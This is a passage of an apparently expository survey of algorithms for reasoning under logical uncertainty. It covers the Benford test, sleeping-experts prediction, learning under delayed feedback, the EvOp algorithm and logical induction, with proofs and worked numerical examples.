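The first lemma shows that a good P always has a low score. Let P* be p rounded down to a multiple of 1/N. Take Z as the class, and let Y be any challenger. The sentences that both programs accept are a selection from S made by Y, so by the definition of an irreducible pattern

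|F − p| < c · K(Y) · √(log log Q) / √Q.

Rounding adds at most 1/N to the gap. Since Q is at most N, this is no more than 1/√Q, and so no more than K(Z) · K(Y) · √(log log Q)/√Q. Adding the two bounds and dividing by the units of the score gives a scaled gap below c + K(Z). Call this number C. K(Z) is also below C, so B(Z, Y, P*) < C for every challenger Y. (The last step of the printed proof has this inequality the wrong way round, but the lemma itself states it correctly. When Q is below 3, the definition gives no bound, but the scaled gap is then less than 1.5, so a slightly larger C covers that case.)

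The second lemma shows that every bad P eventually has a high score. Suppose P differs from p by at least ε, and take Z as the challenger. Any class X with K(X) ≥ C has a score of at least C, so only finitely many programs need checking. If C is 21, there are fewer than 2^21 (about two million).

Each remaining X selects a subset of S. If the subset is finite, X rejects all later members of S and drops out of the search. If it is infinite, Q grows without limit as N grows, because every member of S has a proof or a disproof and T(N) steps eventually suffice to find it. F then approaches p, and the triangle inequality gives

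scaled gap ≥ ε · √Q / (K(Z) · √(log log Q)) − c.

The right side grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds C for every one of these programs.

Together, the lemmas imply that for large enough N, P* scores below C, while every P at least ε from p scores at least C. The algorithm outputs the P with the lowest score, so its output is within ε of p. Since this holds for every ε > 0, the outputs converge to p. The same argument works if the algorithm picks one class X before the challengers respond, instead of a separate class for each challenger.

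If the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2), as conjectured, the algorithm passes the Benford test. The theorem doesn't depend on that conjecture.

### How many settled sentences it takes

Suppose the class X has a program of 20 bits, the challenger Y has one of 10 bits, and 30.1% of the sentences that both accept are true. The candidate P = 0.301 has a score of 20, because its scaled gap is zero and K(X) is 20. The candidate P = 0.40 is wrong by 0.099, but its score also stays at 20 until its scaled gap exceeds that number:

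| Settled sentences | Scaled gap for P = 0.40 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 1 million | 6.1 | 20 |
| 10 million | 18.8 | 20 |
| 100 million | 58.0 | 58.0 |

The two candidates tie until about 11.4 million sentences have been settled. A statistician who already knew the right class would need only about 200 sentences to separate 0.301 from 0.40 by three standard deviations.

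The tie also affects the output. At 11.4 million settled sentences, every P between about 0.202 and 0.400 scores 20. The code tries the candidates from 0 upwards and changes its choice only for a strictly lower score, so with only these two programs it would output about 0.202. The output would come within 0.01 of the true frequency only after about 1.2 billion settled sentences.

In general, the number of settled sentences needed to rule out a P that is wrong by g is about

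Q ≈ (K(X) · K(Y) / g)² · log log Q.

Longer programs require far more settled sentences. If X and Y each had 1,000 bits, ruling out 0.40 would take about 3.6 × 10^14. Replacing K(Y) with its square root, both in the score and in the definition of an irreducible pattern, would reduce the number needed in the first example from 11.4 million to about 1.1 million. A random coin would still satisfy the stricter definition, and the proof would work the same way.

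These counts understate the delay, because the algorithm must also settle the sentences. Q cannot exceed N, so 11.4 million settled sentences require N to be at least 11.4 million. With T(N) = N², a single answer then takes about 10^44 steps.

The Benford sentences are a far more extreme case. The first two are easy to settle, and both are false. If direct calculation is the only way to settle the third, the proof search will not do so until T(N) is a power tower with trillions of levels. Until then, the class has two settled members, the scaled gap is at most 1.5, and every P scores at most K(Z), where Z is the program that recognises the Benford sentences. The easier powers of 3 could make the algorithm favour 0.301 only through classes with shorter programs than Z. A person, by contrast, answers 0.301 immediately by treating 3↑³3 as a typical power of 3.

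The theorem gives no convergence rate. How large N must be depends on the constant c, on how long it takes to settle the members of S, and on when the last misleading short program is eliminated. None of these is available to the algorithm in advance, so its output doesn't indicate how close it is to p.

### Coherence and unsettled members

The algorithm assigns only one probability to each sentence, so it cannot revise its answer after more computation. Garrabrant and colleagues simulate this revision by adding double negations. The sentences ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on are equivalent, but each comes later in the list than the one before and so gets more computing time. If ψ is provable, these sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the outputs converge to 1. If ψ is disprovable, the outputs converge to 0.

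If ψ is independent, no member of this sequence is ever proved or disproved, and it is unclear whether the outputs converge. The algorithm's probabilities for "ψ and χ" and "ψ and not χ" also need not add up to its probability for ψ. The 2015 preprint leaves open whether any machine can pass the generalised test and also converge on every sentence, even to incoherent limits.

A related weakness is the rule that stops the count at the first unsettled member, though the rule does guard against a biased sample. Suppose half the sentences in a class are true, the true ones have short proofs, and the false ones have only long disproofs. A learner that skipped unsettled sentences might count thousands of true ones before it found the first disproof. With the stopping rule, the count ends at the first hard sentence. The frequency may still be misleading, but Q is then small, so the score gives the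 frequency little weight. The rule also ensures that the algorithm counts an initial stretch of the class, which is what the definition of an irreducible pattern covers.

The drawback is that one independent sentence ends the count permanently. If 1% of the members of a class are independent and they appear at random, the count typically ends after about 100 sentences. With the programs of 20 and 10 bits, the scaled gap for P = 0.40 would then stay below 0.1 forever, and the algorithm would never learn the frequency from that class, no matter how many later members had proofs. *Benford Test with Gaps* notes that all the methods its author knew for passing the Benford test relied on this stopping rule, and that the rule seemed to keep them from being coherent.

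## Predictors that may abstain, and answers that arrive late

The Benford algorithm stops counting at the first sentence it can't settle, because it cannot find out whether the answer is late or will never come. Garrabrant's next series of posts treats these as separate problems. A learner must predict the bits of an environment E and has about A(n)² steps for question n, where A is a fast-growing function. Its rivals are programs that get about A(n) steps. Garrabrant distinguishes three settings by when the answers arrive:

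- With prompt answers, E settles question n within A(n + 1) steps, so the learner can compute every earlier answer before it makes the next prediction.
- With late answers, E settles every question eventually, but the learner may have to make any number of other predictions first.
- With missing answers, E runs forever on some questions, and only the predictions on the remaining ones count.

Suppose A(n) = 2^(3^n), which gives 8, 512 and about 134 million for the first three questions. At question 2 the learner has about 262,000 steps. With prompt answers, E may need 134 million steps for question 2, so the learner has to guess. But it can look up the answer to question 1 in at most 512 steps.

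Some answers in mathematics never arrive, because a proof search never finishes on an independent sentence. Garrabrant would have been happy with a solution for late answers only, which he thought would bring most of the benefit. The Benford algorithm was somewhat encouraging, because he had designed it for late answers and it also handled ones that never arrive.

### Crediting a program that abstains

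*Subsequence Induction (draft)* describes an algorithm for prompt answers. Each program in a list may answer a question with a probability or abstain, and a program that runs out of time counts as abstaining. The learner gives every program a starting weight, with a total of 1, and handles each question as follows:

1. It forecasts the weighted average of the probabilities from the programs that speak.
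2. When the answer arrives, it multiplies the weight of each program that spoke by the probability that program gave to the answer.
3. It multiplies the weight of each program that abstained by the probability that the learner itself gave to the answer.

Consider two programs and two questions, both with the correct answer 1. Program A always answers 1/2, and program B answers only question 2.

| | Program A | Program B | Learner |
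| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Question 1, probability of a 1 | 0.5 | abstains | 0.5 |
| Weight after question 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Question 2, probability of a 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weight after question 2 | 0.125 | 0.225 | |

The weights add up to 1 at the start, 0.5 after question 1 and 0.35 after question 2. The total always equals the product of the probabilities the learner gave to the right answers so far, here 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.35. If the learner gave the right answer to a question probability q, the combined weight of the programs that made a prediction is multiplied by q, because q is the weighted average of the probabilities they gave to that answer. The weight of each program that abstained is multiplied by q by definition.

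The guarantee follows in two lines. A single program's weight cannot exceed the total, so for a program with starting weight w,

w · (its probabilities where it spoke) · (the learner's where it abstained) ≤ (the learner's probabilities everywhere),

where each bracket stands for the product of the probabilities given to the correct answers. The learner's probabilities on the questions where the program abstained appear on both sides and cancel:

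learner's total probability on the program's questions ≥ w · the program's total probability on them.

The cancellation requires that the learner never give the truth a probability of zero. A program that answers 1/2 to everything ensures this, and also that at least one program always gives an answer.

The learner's log loss on those questions, measured in bits, exceeds the program's by at most log2(1/w). If w is 2^−10, the excess is at most 10 bits over the whole infinite sequence. For example, suppose B has this weight, always gives probability 1 to the right answer when it doesn't abstain, and has only program A as a rival. On B's first question the learner forecasts about 0.5005. After ten of B's questions the learner's total loss on them is 9.0 bits, B's weight is about equal to A's, and the next forecast is about 0.75. All of B's later questions together add only one more bit. These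 figures don't depend on how many other questions come in between or how badly the learner does on them.

An ordinary Bayesian mixture has no such protection. In Garrabrant's earlier example, a hypothesis gained weight by predicting the odd bits well, then lost it by predicting the even bits wrongly. A program that predicts only the even bits and abstains on the rest would limit the damage. Once the learner predicts the odd bits well, the abstaining program gets credit for those predictions too, so the rival hypothesis can't gain weight relative to it on those bits. The abstaining program serves as the copying hypothesis that M's class lacks, because the learner here always finishes its own forecast and can use it wherever the program abstains.

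The draft also claims that the learner passes the generalised Benford test for coins with a rational probability, since some program can answer with that probability on the pattern and abstain elsewhere. The frequency in the original Benford test, log10(2), is irrational, so a program would have to answer with fractions that get closer and closer to it. A larger obstacle is that a proof search does not produce answers promptly, and every attempt to extend the algorithm to handle late answers had failed when the draft appeared.

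### Sleeping experts

A commenter on the draft recognised the algorithm as a standard one from online learning, the study of predictors that learn from one outcome at a time. It belongs to the "sleeping experts" setting, in which an expert is asleep when it declines to predict. In 1997, Freund, Schapire and colleagues gave the method a general form in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. They credit the setting to Avrim Blum, who had assumed that some experts never make a mistake and that at least one of these is always awake. Another commenter compared the learner to a prediction market, an interpretation later used in logical induction.

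They wanted to sort news articles by topic. Each word can have its own expert, which predicts only on articles that contain the word. There may be around 100,000 experts, but only a few predict on each article, so the method needs little computation.

Freund and colleagues leave the weights of sleeping experts unchanged and rescale the weights of the others so that their total stays the same. This is the draft's rule with every weight divided by q. Their theorem holds even if an adversary chooses which experts sleep, what the others predict and what the outcome is. Since there may be no expert who is always awake, they compare the learner with a fixed mixture of experts, counting each round in proportion to the share of the mixture that is awake. When the mixture consists of a single expert, this gives the log2(1/w) bound again.

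*Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) extends guarantees of this type to a wider family of loss functions, again counting only the steps on which the expert is awake. The rule is still used in practice. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) assigns each sleeping expert the weighted average of the awake experts' predictions.

### Why late answers break the method

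The proof requires the learner to update its weights between predictions. Suppose it must make 1,000 predictions before it sees any answers, and that B, with its weight of 2^−10, is right about all of them. The learner assigns probability 0.5005 to the correct answer every time and loses about 999 bits instead of 10. B gets almost all the weight once the answers arrive, but that is too late to reduce this loss.

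A learner can tolerate the extra loss from a fixed delay. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies a learner's excess loss when an adversary picks the outcomes, but only adds to it when the outcomes are random. In mathematics the delays keep growing, so no fixed multiple bounds their effect.

A follow-up to the XOR counterexample, *second failure of inductive learning with a delay in feedback*, shows that growing delays can also prevent the learner from ever settling on the right forecaster. Let f(k) be a bit that takes 2^k steps to compute and looks like a fair coin toss to any faster program. The answer to question n is f(k), where k is the largest square number up to n. Questions 729 to 783 therefore all have the answer f(729), since 729 is 27² and the next square is 784. A program limited to about n² steps can't compute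 f(k) in time, so it should answer 1/2.

Program G answers 2/3 when k is the square of one of the numbers 3↑ᵐ3 from the Benford test, and 1/2 otherwise. The first of these runs starts at 729. The second starts at the square of 7,625,597,484,987 and has about 15 trillion questions, all with the same answer. If that answer is 1, G gains 0.415 bits per question over a program that always answers 1/2, or 6.3 trillion bits in total. If it is 0, G loses 8.9 trillion bits. Either result far outweighs the first run, which changed the score by at most 32 bits, and the third run will far outweigh the second.

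G has no information about f, yet after about half of the special runs it has a very large lead over the correct answer of 1/2. A learner that ranks programs by their total score therefore keeps returning to G. According to the post, every algorithm its author and colleagues had considered fails in this way, including SIA and the Benford algorithm.

The post also points to a difference between G and the constant 1/2 that a better algorithm might use. A program can copy G but answer 1/2 to the first question of each special run. It then differs from G once per run, so the differences depend on separate coin tosses, and it gains an average of 0.085 bits each time. Its lead over G eventually grows without limit. No fast program can build a lasting lead of this kind over the constant 1/2.

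The same difficulty can arise with mathematical sentences. In the "entangled Benford test", question n is whether 3↑ᵐ3 begins with a 1, where m is √n rounded down. About 2√n questions in a row therefore concern the same digit. The learner has 2^n steps and should still converge to log10(2).

### No forecaster keeps its regret low

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies the problem in a truly random environment, so each question has a correct probability, which the digits of π do not have in any agreed sense. Forecasters see the answers that have arrived so far and may abstain.

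The usual measure of a learner in this field is its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster on the list. A learner is consistent if its expected regret per prediction goes to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues show that consistency is impossible in general when delays are unbounded.

In their environment, predictors get one question about a fair coin toss, ten about a second toss, a hundred about a third, and so on. All the questions about a toss come before any answer about it. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The best forecast is always 1/2, with a loss of 1/4 per question. The list also contains two "gamblers", one that always forecasts 1 and one that always forecasts 0.

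After four coins there have been 1,111 questions, 1,000 of them about the fourth coin. One of the two gamblers was right about that coin, so its total loss is at most 111. The forecaster that always answers 1/2 has lost about 278. No learner can expect to lose less than that, because nothing it sees bears on the coin it is asked about. The same proportions hold after every coin, so a learner's expected regret at those points is at least 15% of the number of questions.

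Giving later questions less weight, for example in proportion to 1/n, removes the gamblers' advantage in this environment, because every coin then counts about equally. But if the environment instead asks about the kth coin 10^(10^k) times, the latest coin again carries about nine tenths of the weight. One could choose a new weighting for each environment, but Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as little better than building in the right forecaster from the start.

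The impossibility result is about regret, and the gamblers do well in these sums only by luck. A learner could still converge to 1/2 here if it had a better way to compare forecasters.

### Testing forecasters one answer at a time

Garrabrant and colleagues propose an algorithm called EvOp, short for "eventually optimal", that compares two forecasters on only a few of their predictions. It goes through the questions in order until the two disagree by more than 1/m, for some whole number m, and uses that question as a test. EvOp then ignores all further questions until the test's answer arrives, and then looks for the next disagreement. Each forecaster therefore has the previous test's answer before making its next tested prediction, so it can't gamble on the same unknown outcome in many tests.

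For squared error, each test adds to the score of forecaster i against challenger j the amount

loss of i − loss of j − ε/m²,

where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and a low score is good. The last term is a small allowance in favour of the forecaster under examination. With m = 3 and ε = 1/2, it is about 0.056. The gambler that always bets on heads then fares as follows against the constant 1/2:

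| Coin | Loss of the gambler | Loss of the constant 1/2 | Change in the gambler's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 0 | 0.25 | −0.306 |
| Tails | 1 | 0.25 | +0.694 |

The gambler's score against the constant 1/2 rises by an average of 0.194 per coin, no matter how many questions each coin has. The score of the constant 1/2 against the gambler falls by an average of 0.306 per coin.

EvOp numbers the forecasters from 1 and adds i − j − m to each score. This favours forecasters early in the list and discounts challengers that are late in it or disagree only slightly. EvOp then finds each forecaster's highest, and so worst, score over all challengers and all m. Among the forecasters that answer the current question, it copies the one whose worst score is lowest. The Benford algorithm uses challengers in much the same way, to stop a misleading class from winning.

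Convergence depends on the list containing a Bayes-optimal forecaster. Here, this means that each of its forecasts has the lowest expected loss given the answers so far, and that it makes forecasts only on questions whose answers eventually arrive. It may abstain on all other questions.

The proof first shows that this forecaster's worst score stays below some limit B with probability one. On the test questions, a challenger can beat the forecaster only by luck, and because of the allowance it needs more luck as the number of tests grows. The chance that a given challenger ever pushes the score above a level λ falls exponentially in λ. The terms j and m make these chances small enough that their sum over the infinitely many challengers is finite.

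The second half of the proof concerns a forecaster that answers the same questions as the optimal one but keeps disagreeing with it by more than some fixed amount. Under squared error, a disagreement of size d adds an average of d² to its error per test. Since d exceeds 1/m, this is more than the allowance of ε/m², and its score grows without limit. Forecaster i always has a worst score of at least i − 1, so only finitely many forecasters can remain below B. Each of these either stops answering the optimal forecaster's questions or comes to agree with it, so EvOp's forecasts converge to the optimal ones.

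### How long convergence takes

Sparse tests make EvOp extremely slow. In the coin environment, raising the gambler's score by 5 points takes about 26 coins, which involve more than 10^25 questions.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a time bound for a finite list of forecasters that answer every question and keep disagreeing. Let g(t) be a time by which the answer to question t has arrived, and let h(t) be a time by which every rival has disagreed with the optimal forecaster again after time t. A test that starts at time t ends at about h(g(t)), and the next test starts from there. The number of tests needed for a failure chance of at most p grows only like log(1/p), but each additional test applies the fast-growing function h(g(t)) once more.

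Suppose the forecasters always disagree and the answer to question t arrives at time 2^t. Starting from time 1, the tests end at about times 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The fifth ends at 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that "weak" is an understatement for such bounds. If the questions ask for the outputs of arbitrary programs, some answers never arrive and there is no bound.

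Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, defends this style of research against a reviewer who objected to the running time of a companion algorithm. He writes that the aim was never a practical method, and that a doubly exponential algorithm is progress because it is computable, unlike the existing ideals of induction. This is a fair defence of the running time, but it does not apply to EvOp's delay, because a faster computer would not help a learner that has to wait for the answers.

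### What the theorem leaves out

Subsequence induction does at least about as well as every program on its list, but EvOp's guarantee applies only where a Bayes-optimal forecaster exists. If the best available forecaster for some class of questions is good but not quite Bayes-optimal, the theorem doesn't guarantee that EvOp will find it. Garrabrant and colleagues leave this problem open.

They also do not prove anything about theorems or the digits of π, which are not random. Their two lemmas hold with probability one, and therefore for Martin-Löf random sequences such as the digits of Ω. This does not help, because no computable forecaster can do better than 1/2 on Ω. They need a definition of sequences that look random to polynomial-time forecasters, and they knew of no satisfactory one. They expect that EvOp would succeed on such sequences, since a forecaster that beat the optimal one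 would show that the sequence was not random in this sense.

There is also no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities to be coherent. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) presented EvOp together with a separate algorithm for a property called inductive coherence. For example, an inductively coherent learner comes to treat a series of sentences that provably exclude one another as exclusive before it has proved each case. The two methods were hard to combine. Soares thought neither paper was especially compelling alone, and wrote that trying to get both properties at once led to logical induction.

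### Classes that contain independent sentences

EvOp's guarantee does not cover a forecaster that makes a prediction on a question whose answer never arrives. EvOp also has the same weakness as the Benford algorithm's stopping rule. If it picks an independent sentence as a test question for comparing two forecasters, it waits forever for the answer, and the comparison goes no further.

*Benford Test with Gaps* is about how a learner should assign probabilities to a class of sentences when some of them are independent. Suppose that, to any fast program, each sentence seems to be provable, disprovable or independent at random, with probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q. This extends the idea of an irreducible pattern, though the post deliberately leaves the exact definition open. A learner passes the test with gaps if its probabilities on the class get arbitrarily close to the range from p to 1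 − q. The lower end is the share of true sentences if all the independent ones count as false, and the upper end is the share if they all count as true. With p = q = 1/3, any probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 are acceptable, and they need not converge.

No learner can converge for every class to p/(p + q), the frequency of provable sentences among the settled ones, which is 1/2 in this example. The proof constructs a class that depends on the learner's own forecasts.

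Start with sentences that are provable, disprovable or independent with probability 1/3 each. Wherever the nth sentence φ is independent, replace it with

"φ, or the learner gives a probability below 3/5 at least n times",

where the count covers the learner's forecasts on this class. Assume that the new sentence is still independent if its second part is false. (The post adds the second part to every sentence, but its argument works as stated only if the disprovable sentences stay as they are.)

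Suppose the learner gives probabilities below 3/5 only finitely often, say 50 times. The second part is then true only for n up to 50, so at most 50 sentences have changed, and the class still has frequencies of 1/3 each. The learner ought to converge to 1/2. But then its probabilities would be below 3/5 from some point on, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose instead that the learner gives probabilities below 3/5 infinitely often. Then for every n, the count eventually reaches n, and running the learner for long enough proves this. The sentences that were independent in the previous case are now all provable, so the class is 2/3 provable and 1/3 disprovable. The learner should converge to 2/3, but infinitely many of its probabilities are below 3/5.

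A learner can still pass the test with gaps in this construction by always answering 2/3 on the class. Its answers never go below 3/5, so the frequencies stay at 1/3 each, and 2/3 is just inside the permitted range. When the post appeared, however, its author knew of no algorithm that passes the test on every such class.

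## Logical induction and optimal polynomial-time estimators

Logical induction treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Programs trade these shares, and each chooses which sentences to bet on. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that sets the prices day by day so that no fast trading program can make unlimited profits at limited risk. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, presents the method as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

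A hypothesis in M must assign a probability to every bit, while a trader can bet correctly on one narrow class of sentences and ignore the rest. Subsequence induction already let programs abstain, but it needed prompt answers, whereas a trader can buy a share and hold it until a proof arrives.

The standard defence of the probability axioms assumes an opponent who finds every inconsistency, however much computation that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only opponents that run in polynomial time. They list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to be computable and to prevent any efficient opponent from exploiting it, which are two of these properties, and they prove that ten others follow.

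### Proofs, prices and traders

On each day n, a deductive process provides a finite set D_n of proved sentences that includes all sentences from the previous day's set. For example, D_n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A market is a computable table of prices, where P_n(φ) is the price of sentence φ on day n. Every price can change every day, whereas the Benford algorithm never revises the answer it gives for a sentence.

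A trader is a program that writes an order for each day. The order is a formula that gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficient if the time it takes to write the order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The formula must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in the order. Without this rule, some sentences would have no stable price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". At 49 cents χ is true and worth buying, and at 50 cents it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its order changes gradually from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does neither.

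### What counts as exploiting the market

The value of a share is unknown until a proof settles it, so the definition covers every possibility that the proofs so far leave open. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that agrees with D_n and with the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". Such a world may contain contradictions that have not yet been found.

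A trader exploits a market if the trader's net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a program can quickly write down a series of theorems that are all hard to prove, and the market prices each new one at 60 cents. A trader buys one share, waits for the proof, and then buys one share of the latest theorem in the series:

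| Event | Net worth in the worst plausible world | Net worth in the best plausible world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys the first share for $0.60 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| The proof arrives | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Buys the second share for $0.60 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| The proof arrives | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Buys the third share for $0.60 | $0.20 | $1.20 |

The trader never risks more than 60 cents of its own money, and its profit grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep offering such prices.

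The criterion also restricts the prices of independent sentences, even though bets on them never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two sentences, φ and ψ, where the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader can claim a profit of at least $5.

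### How the algorithm sets the prices

The algorithm merges all efficient traders into one fund and then looks for prices at which the fund can't make money.

The algorithm starts from a computable list of traders that includes every efficient one. Some would take unlimited risks, so it gives each trader a budget. If a trader has a budget of b dollars, the algorithm scales down its orders whenever they could bring its total loss above b in some plausible world. Past profits add to what a trader can risk, so a successful trader can place larger orders, much as a successful hypothesis gains weight in a Bayesian mixture.

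Nobody knows in advance which budget a good trader needs, so the fund includes each trader with every budget. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars joins on day k with weight 2^−(k+b). For example, trader 5 with a budget of $3 has weight 1/256. The whole fund can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b · 2^−(k+b) over all k and b.

The day's prices are a fixed point of an adjustment rule. The rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the fund would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the fund would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. The adjustment is continuous because the fund's orders vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the fund buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither kind of trade can earn a profit.

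Suppose only two traders trade on a sentence with price p. One has weight 1/2 and orders 0.9 − p shares, and the other has weight 1/4 and orders 0.3 − p shares. The fund's total order is 0.525 − 0.75p, which is zero at p = 0.70. This is the average of 0.9 and 0.3 with 0.9 counted twice, the same value a Bayesian mixture would give.

A computer can find the fixed point only approximately, but it can keep the fund's possible profit on day n to at most 2^−n dollars. The fund's total profit therefore never exceeds $1. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its budgets would be large enough never to restrict it. The fund would receive a fixed share of that trader's unlimited profits and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its own profits would be unlimited too. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

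### Early belief in theorems

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 50 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining 10 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting prices, written P_∞, form a coherent assignment, because a lasting violation of any probability law would let a trader repeat a profitable combination of trades, such as the one with φ and ψ.

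Demski's prior is also coherent and limit-computable, so these results alone add little. The stronger theorems concern the probability assigned to sentence n on day n. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, and so on in polynomial time, then P_n(φ_n) converges to 1, no matter how long their proofs are.

For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though the axioms can't prove that it always does. Each claim "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, since it can be proved by running the program on n. By day n the price of the nth claim is close to $1, even if that run takes until day 2^n. The proof uses the trader from the table, with an order that fades out smoothly instead of stopping at a threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking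 enough of them.

A similar theorem covers relations between sentences whose truth values are still unknown. If the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each group of k is true, and a program can list the groups in polynomial time, then the sum of the nth group's prices on day n converges to 1. In particular, the sum of the prices of A_n and "not A_n" approaches 1 before either sentence has a proof. Kosoy could not find a proof of this property for M, whose known guarantees concern only the next bit.

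### Profits from a sub-pattern

In Garrabrant's example of false bets, every even-numbered sentence in a list is a theorem, and the odd-numbered sentences follow no usable rule. One hypothesis gains so much weight on the odd-numbered sentences that a Bayesian mixture follows that hypothesis's errors on the even-numbered ones forever.

In a market, traders that profited from the odd sentences might similarly push the price of an even one down to 10 cents. A trader that uses only the rule for even sentences then buys a share for 10 cents and gains 90 cents when the sentence is proved. It doesn't trade on the odd sentences, and the profits that others make there don't reduce its own. If the price of even sentences fell below 99 cents infinitely often, this trader could earn at least one cent infinitely often while risking less than a dollar. The prices of the even sentences must therefore converge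 to $1.

A Bayesian hypothesis loses weight relative to its rivals wherever they predict better, whereas a trader loses money only on its own trades. The market can therefore learn a rule even if no single program in it explains the rest of the sequence.

### Frequencies without a proof in sight

No rule gives the answers for the distant digits of π, so the market should price sentences about them at the frequency with which such sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues define when a list of sentences is unpredictable enough for this. The axioms must prove or disprove every sentence on the list. A weighting gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. An efficient program must write the formula for the weights, which may depend continuously on the market's prices. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences converges to p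 for every such weighting. If a polynomial-time program can also write down the list, then P_n(φ_n) converges to p.

In their example, the nth sentence is the claim that the digit of π at a position given by the Ackermann function is a 7. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 10 cents. The sentences of the Benford test are just as easy to write down, so if they are similarly unpredictable, their prices converge to about 30.1 cents.

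This assumption is weaker than the one behind irreducible patterns in one respect and stronger in another. Unlike the Benford definition, it doesn't require the frequencies to settle at any particular speed. But it lets the weights depend on the market's prices, which take far longer to compute than any efficient program can run, so the sentences must look random even to a program that can read those prices.

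The simple definition also doesn't cover sentences that come in ever larger groups with a common answer, like the questions in EvOp's coin environment. Suppose each group is ten times as large as the last, and all the sentences in a group say that the same digit of π is even. The share of true sentences then swings up and down forever, although a good reasoner would still give each new sentence a probability of 1/2.

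A stronger version of the theorem handles this case. It considers only weightings that put a limited total weight on the sentences between any day n and a later day f(n), for a suitable function f. If f grows fast enough, no such weighting can put most of its weight on one digit, and the prices converge to 50 cents when the digits are unpredictable.

The gamblers from that environment do no harm here because of the budgets. A gambler that buys one share of every sentence at 50 cents risks $500 on the group of 1,000, then $5,000 on the next group. Its possible losses have no limit, so it never counts as exploiting the market, however lucky it has been. With a fixed budget, it can make only small bets on each digit, so its luck on one large group no longer outweighs its earlier results.

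The theorem doesn't cover classes that contain independent sentences. A share in an independent sentence is never settled, so the market can't learn a frequency from it, and the test with gaps needs a separate argument.

### Independent sentences and the universal prior

If the axioms don't refute φ, its limiting price is above zero. The proof uses a trader that starts with $1. It buys one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1 in total. If the price went to zero, the trader would accumulate unlimited shares, each worth $1 in a plausible world where φ is true, and would exploit the market. The limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is therefore strictly between 0 and 1 when the axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, assuming that they prove only truths.

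The Occam bound makes the lower limit depend on simplicity. If the axioms don't refute φ, then

P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^−K(φ)

for a positive constant C that is the same for all sentences. If the axioms don't prove φ, its limiting price is also at least this far below 1. For a sentence with a complexity of 20 bits, the bound is about C divided by a million. Coherent priors such as Demski's have a similar lower bound.

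A similar result holds for whole theories. If a program can list infinitely many axioms that are consistent with those the market already accepts, P_∞ assigns positive probability to all of them being true together. Without this property, a reasoner that started from pure logic could never come to believe ZFC, which has infinitely many axioms.

Solomonoff's problem fits into the same framework. Add new symbols b_1, b_2 and so on to the language, about which the axioms contain nothing, and read b_i as "bit i of the data is 1". The limiting prices then give a probability P_∞(x) to every string x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_∞ dominates the universal semimeasure:

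P_∞(x) ≥ C′ · M(x) for every string x.

By the usual argument, the total log loss from predicting with P_∞ exceeds that of M by at most log2(1/C′) bits on any sequence.

The reverse inequality fails for every constant. A counterexample comes from the requirement that bit i is 1 if the axioms prove sentence i and 0 if they refute it. A program can list all the instances of this requirement, so P_∞ assigns a positive probability to all of them holding together. Under M, the probability that the first n instances hold falls to zero as n grows. Otherwise, random programs would have a positive chance of printing an infinite sequence that separates the theorems from the refutable sentences. A weighted vote among the continuations of one well-chosen program would then compute such a sequence, but no computable one exists.

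This dominance holds only for the limiting prices, which nobody ever sees. The prices on a given day may still be far from them.

### Running time and waiting time

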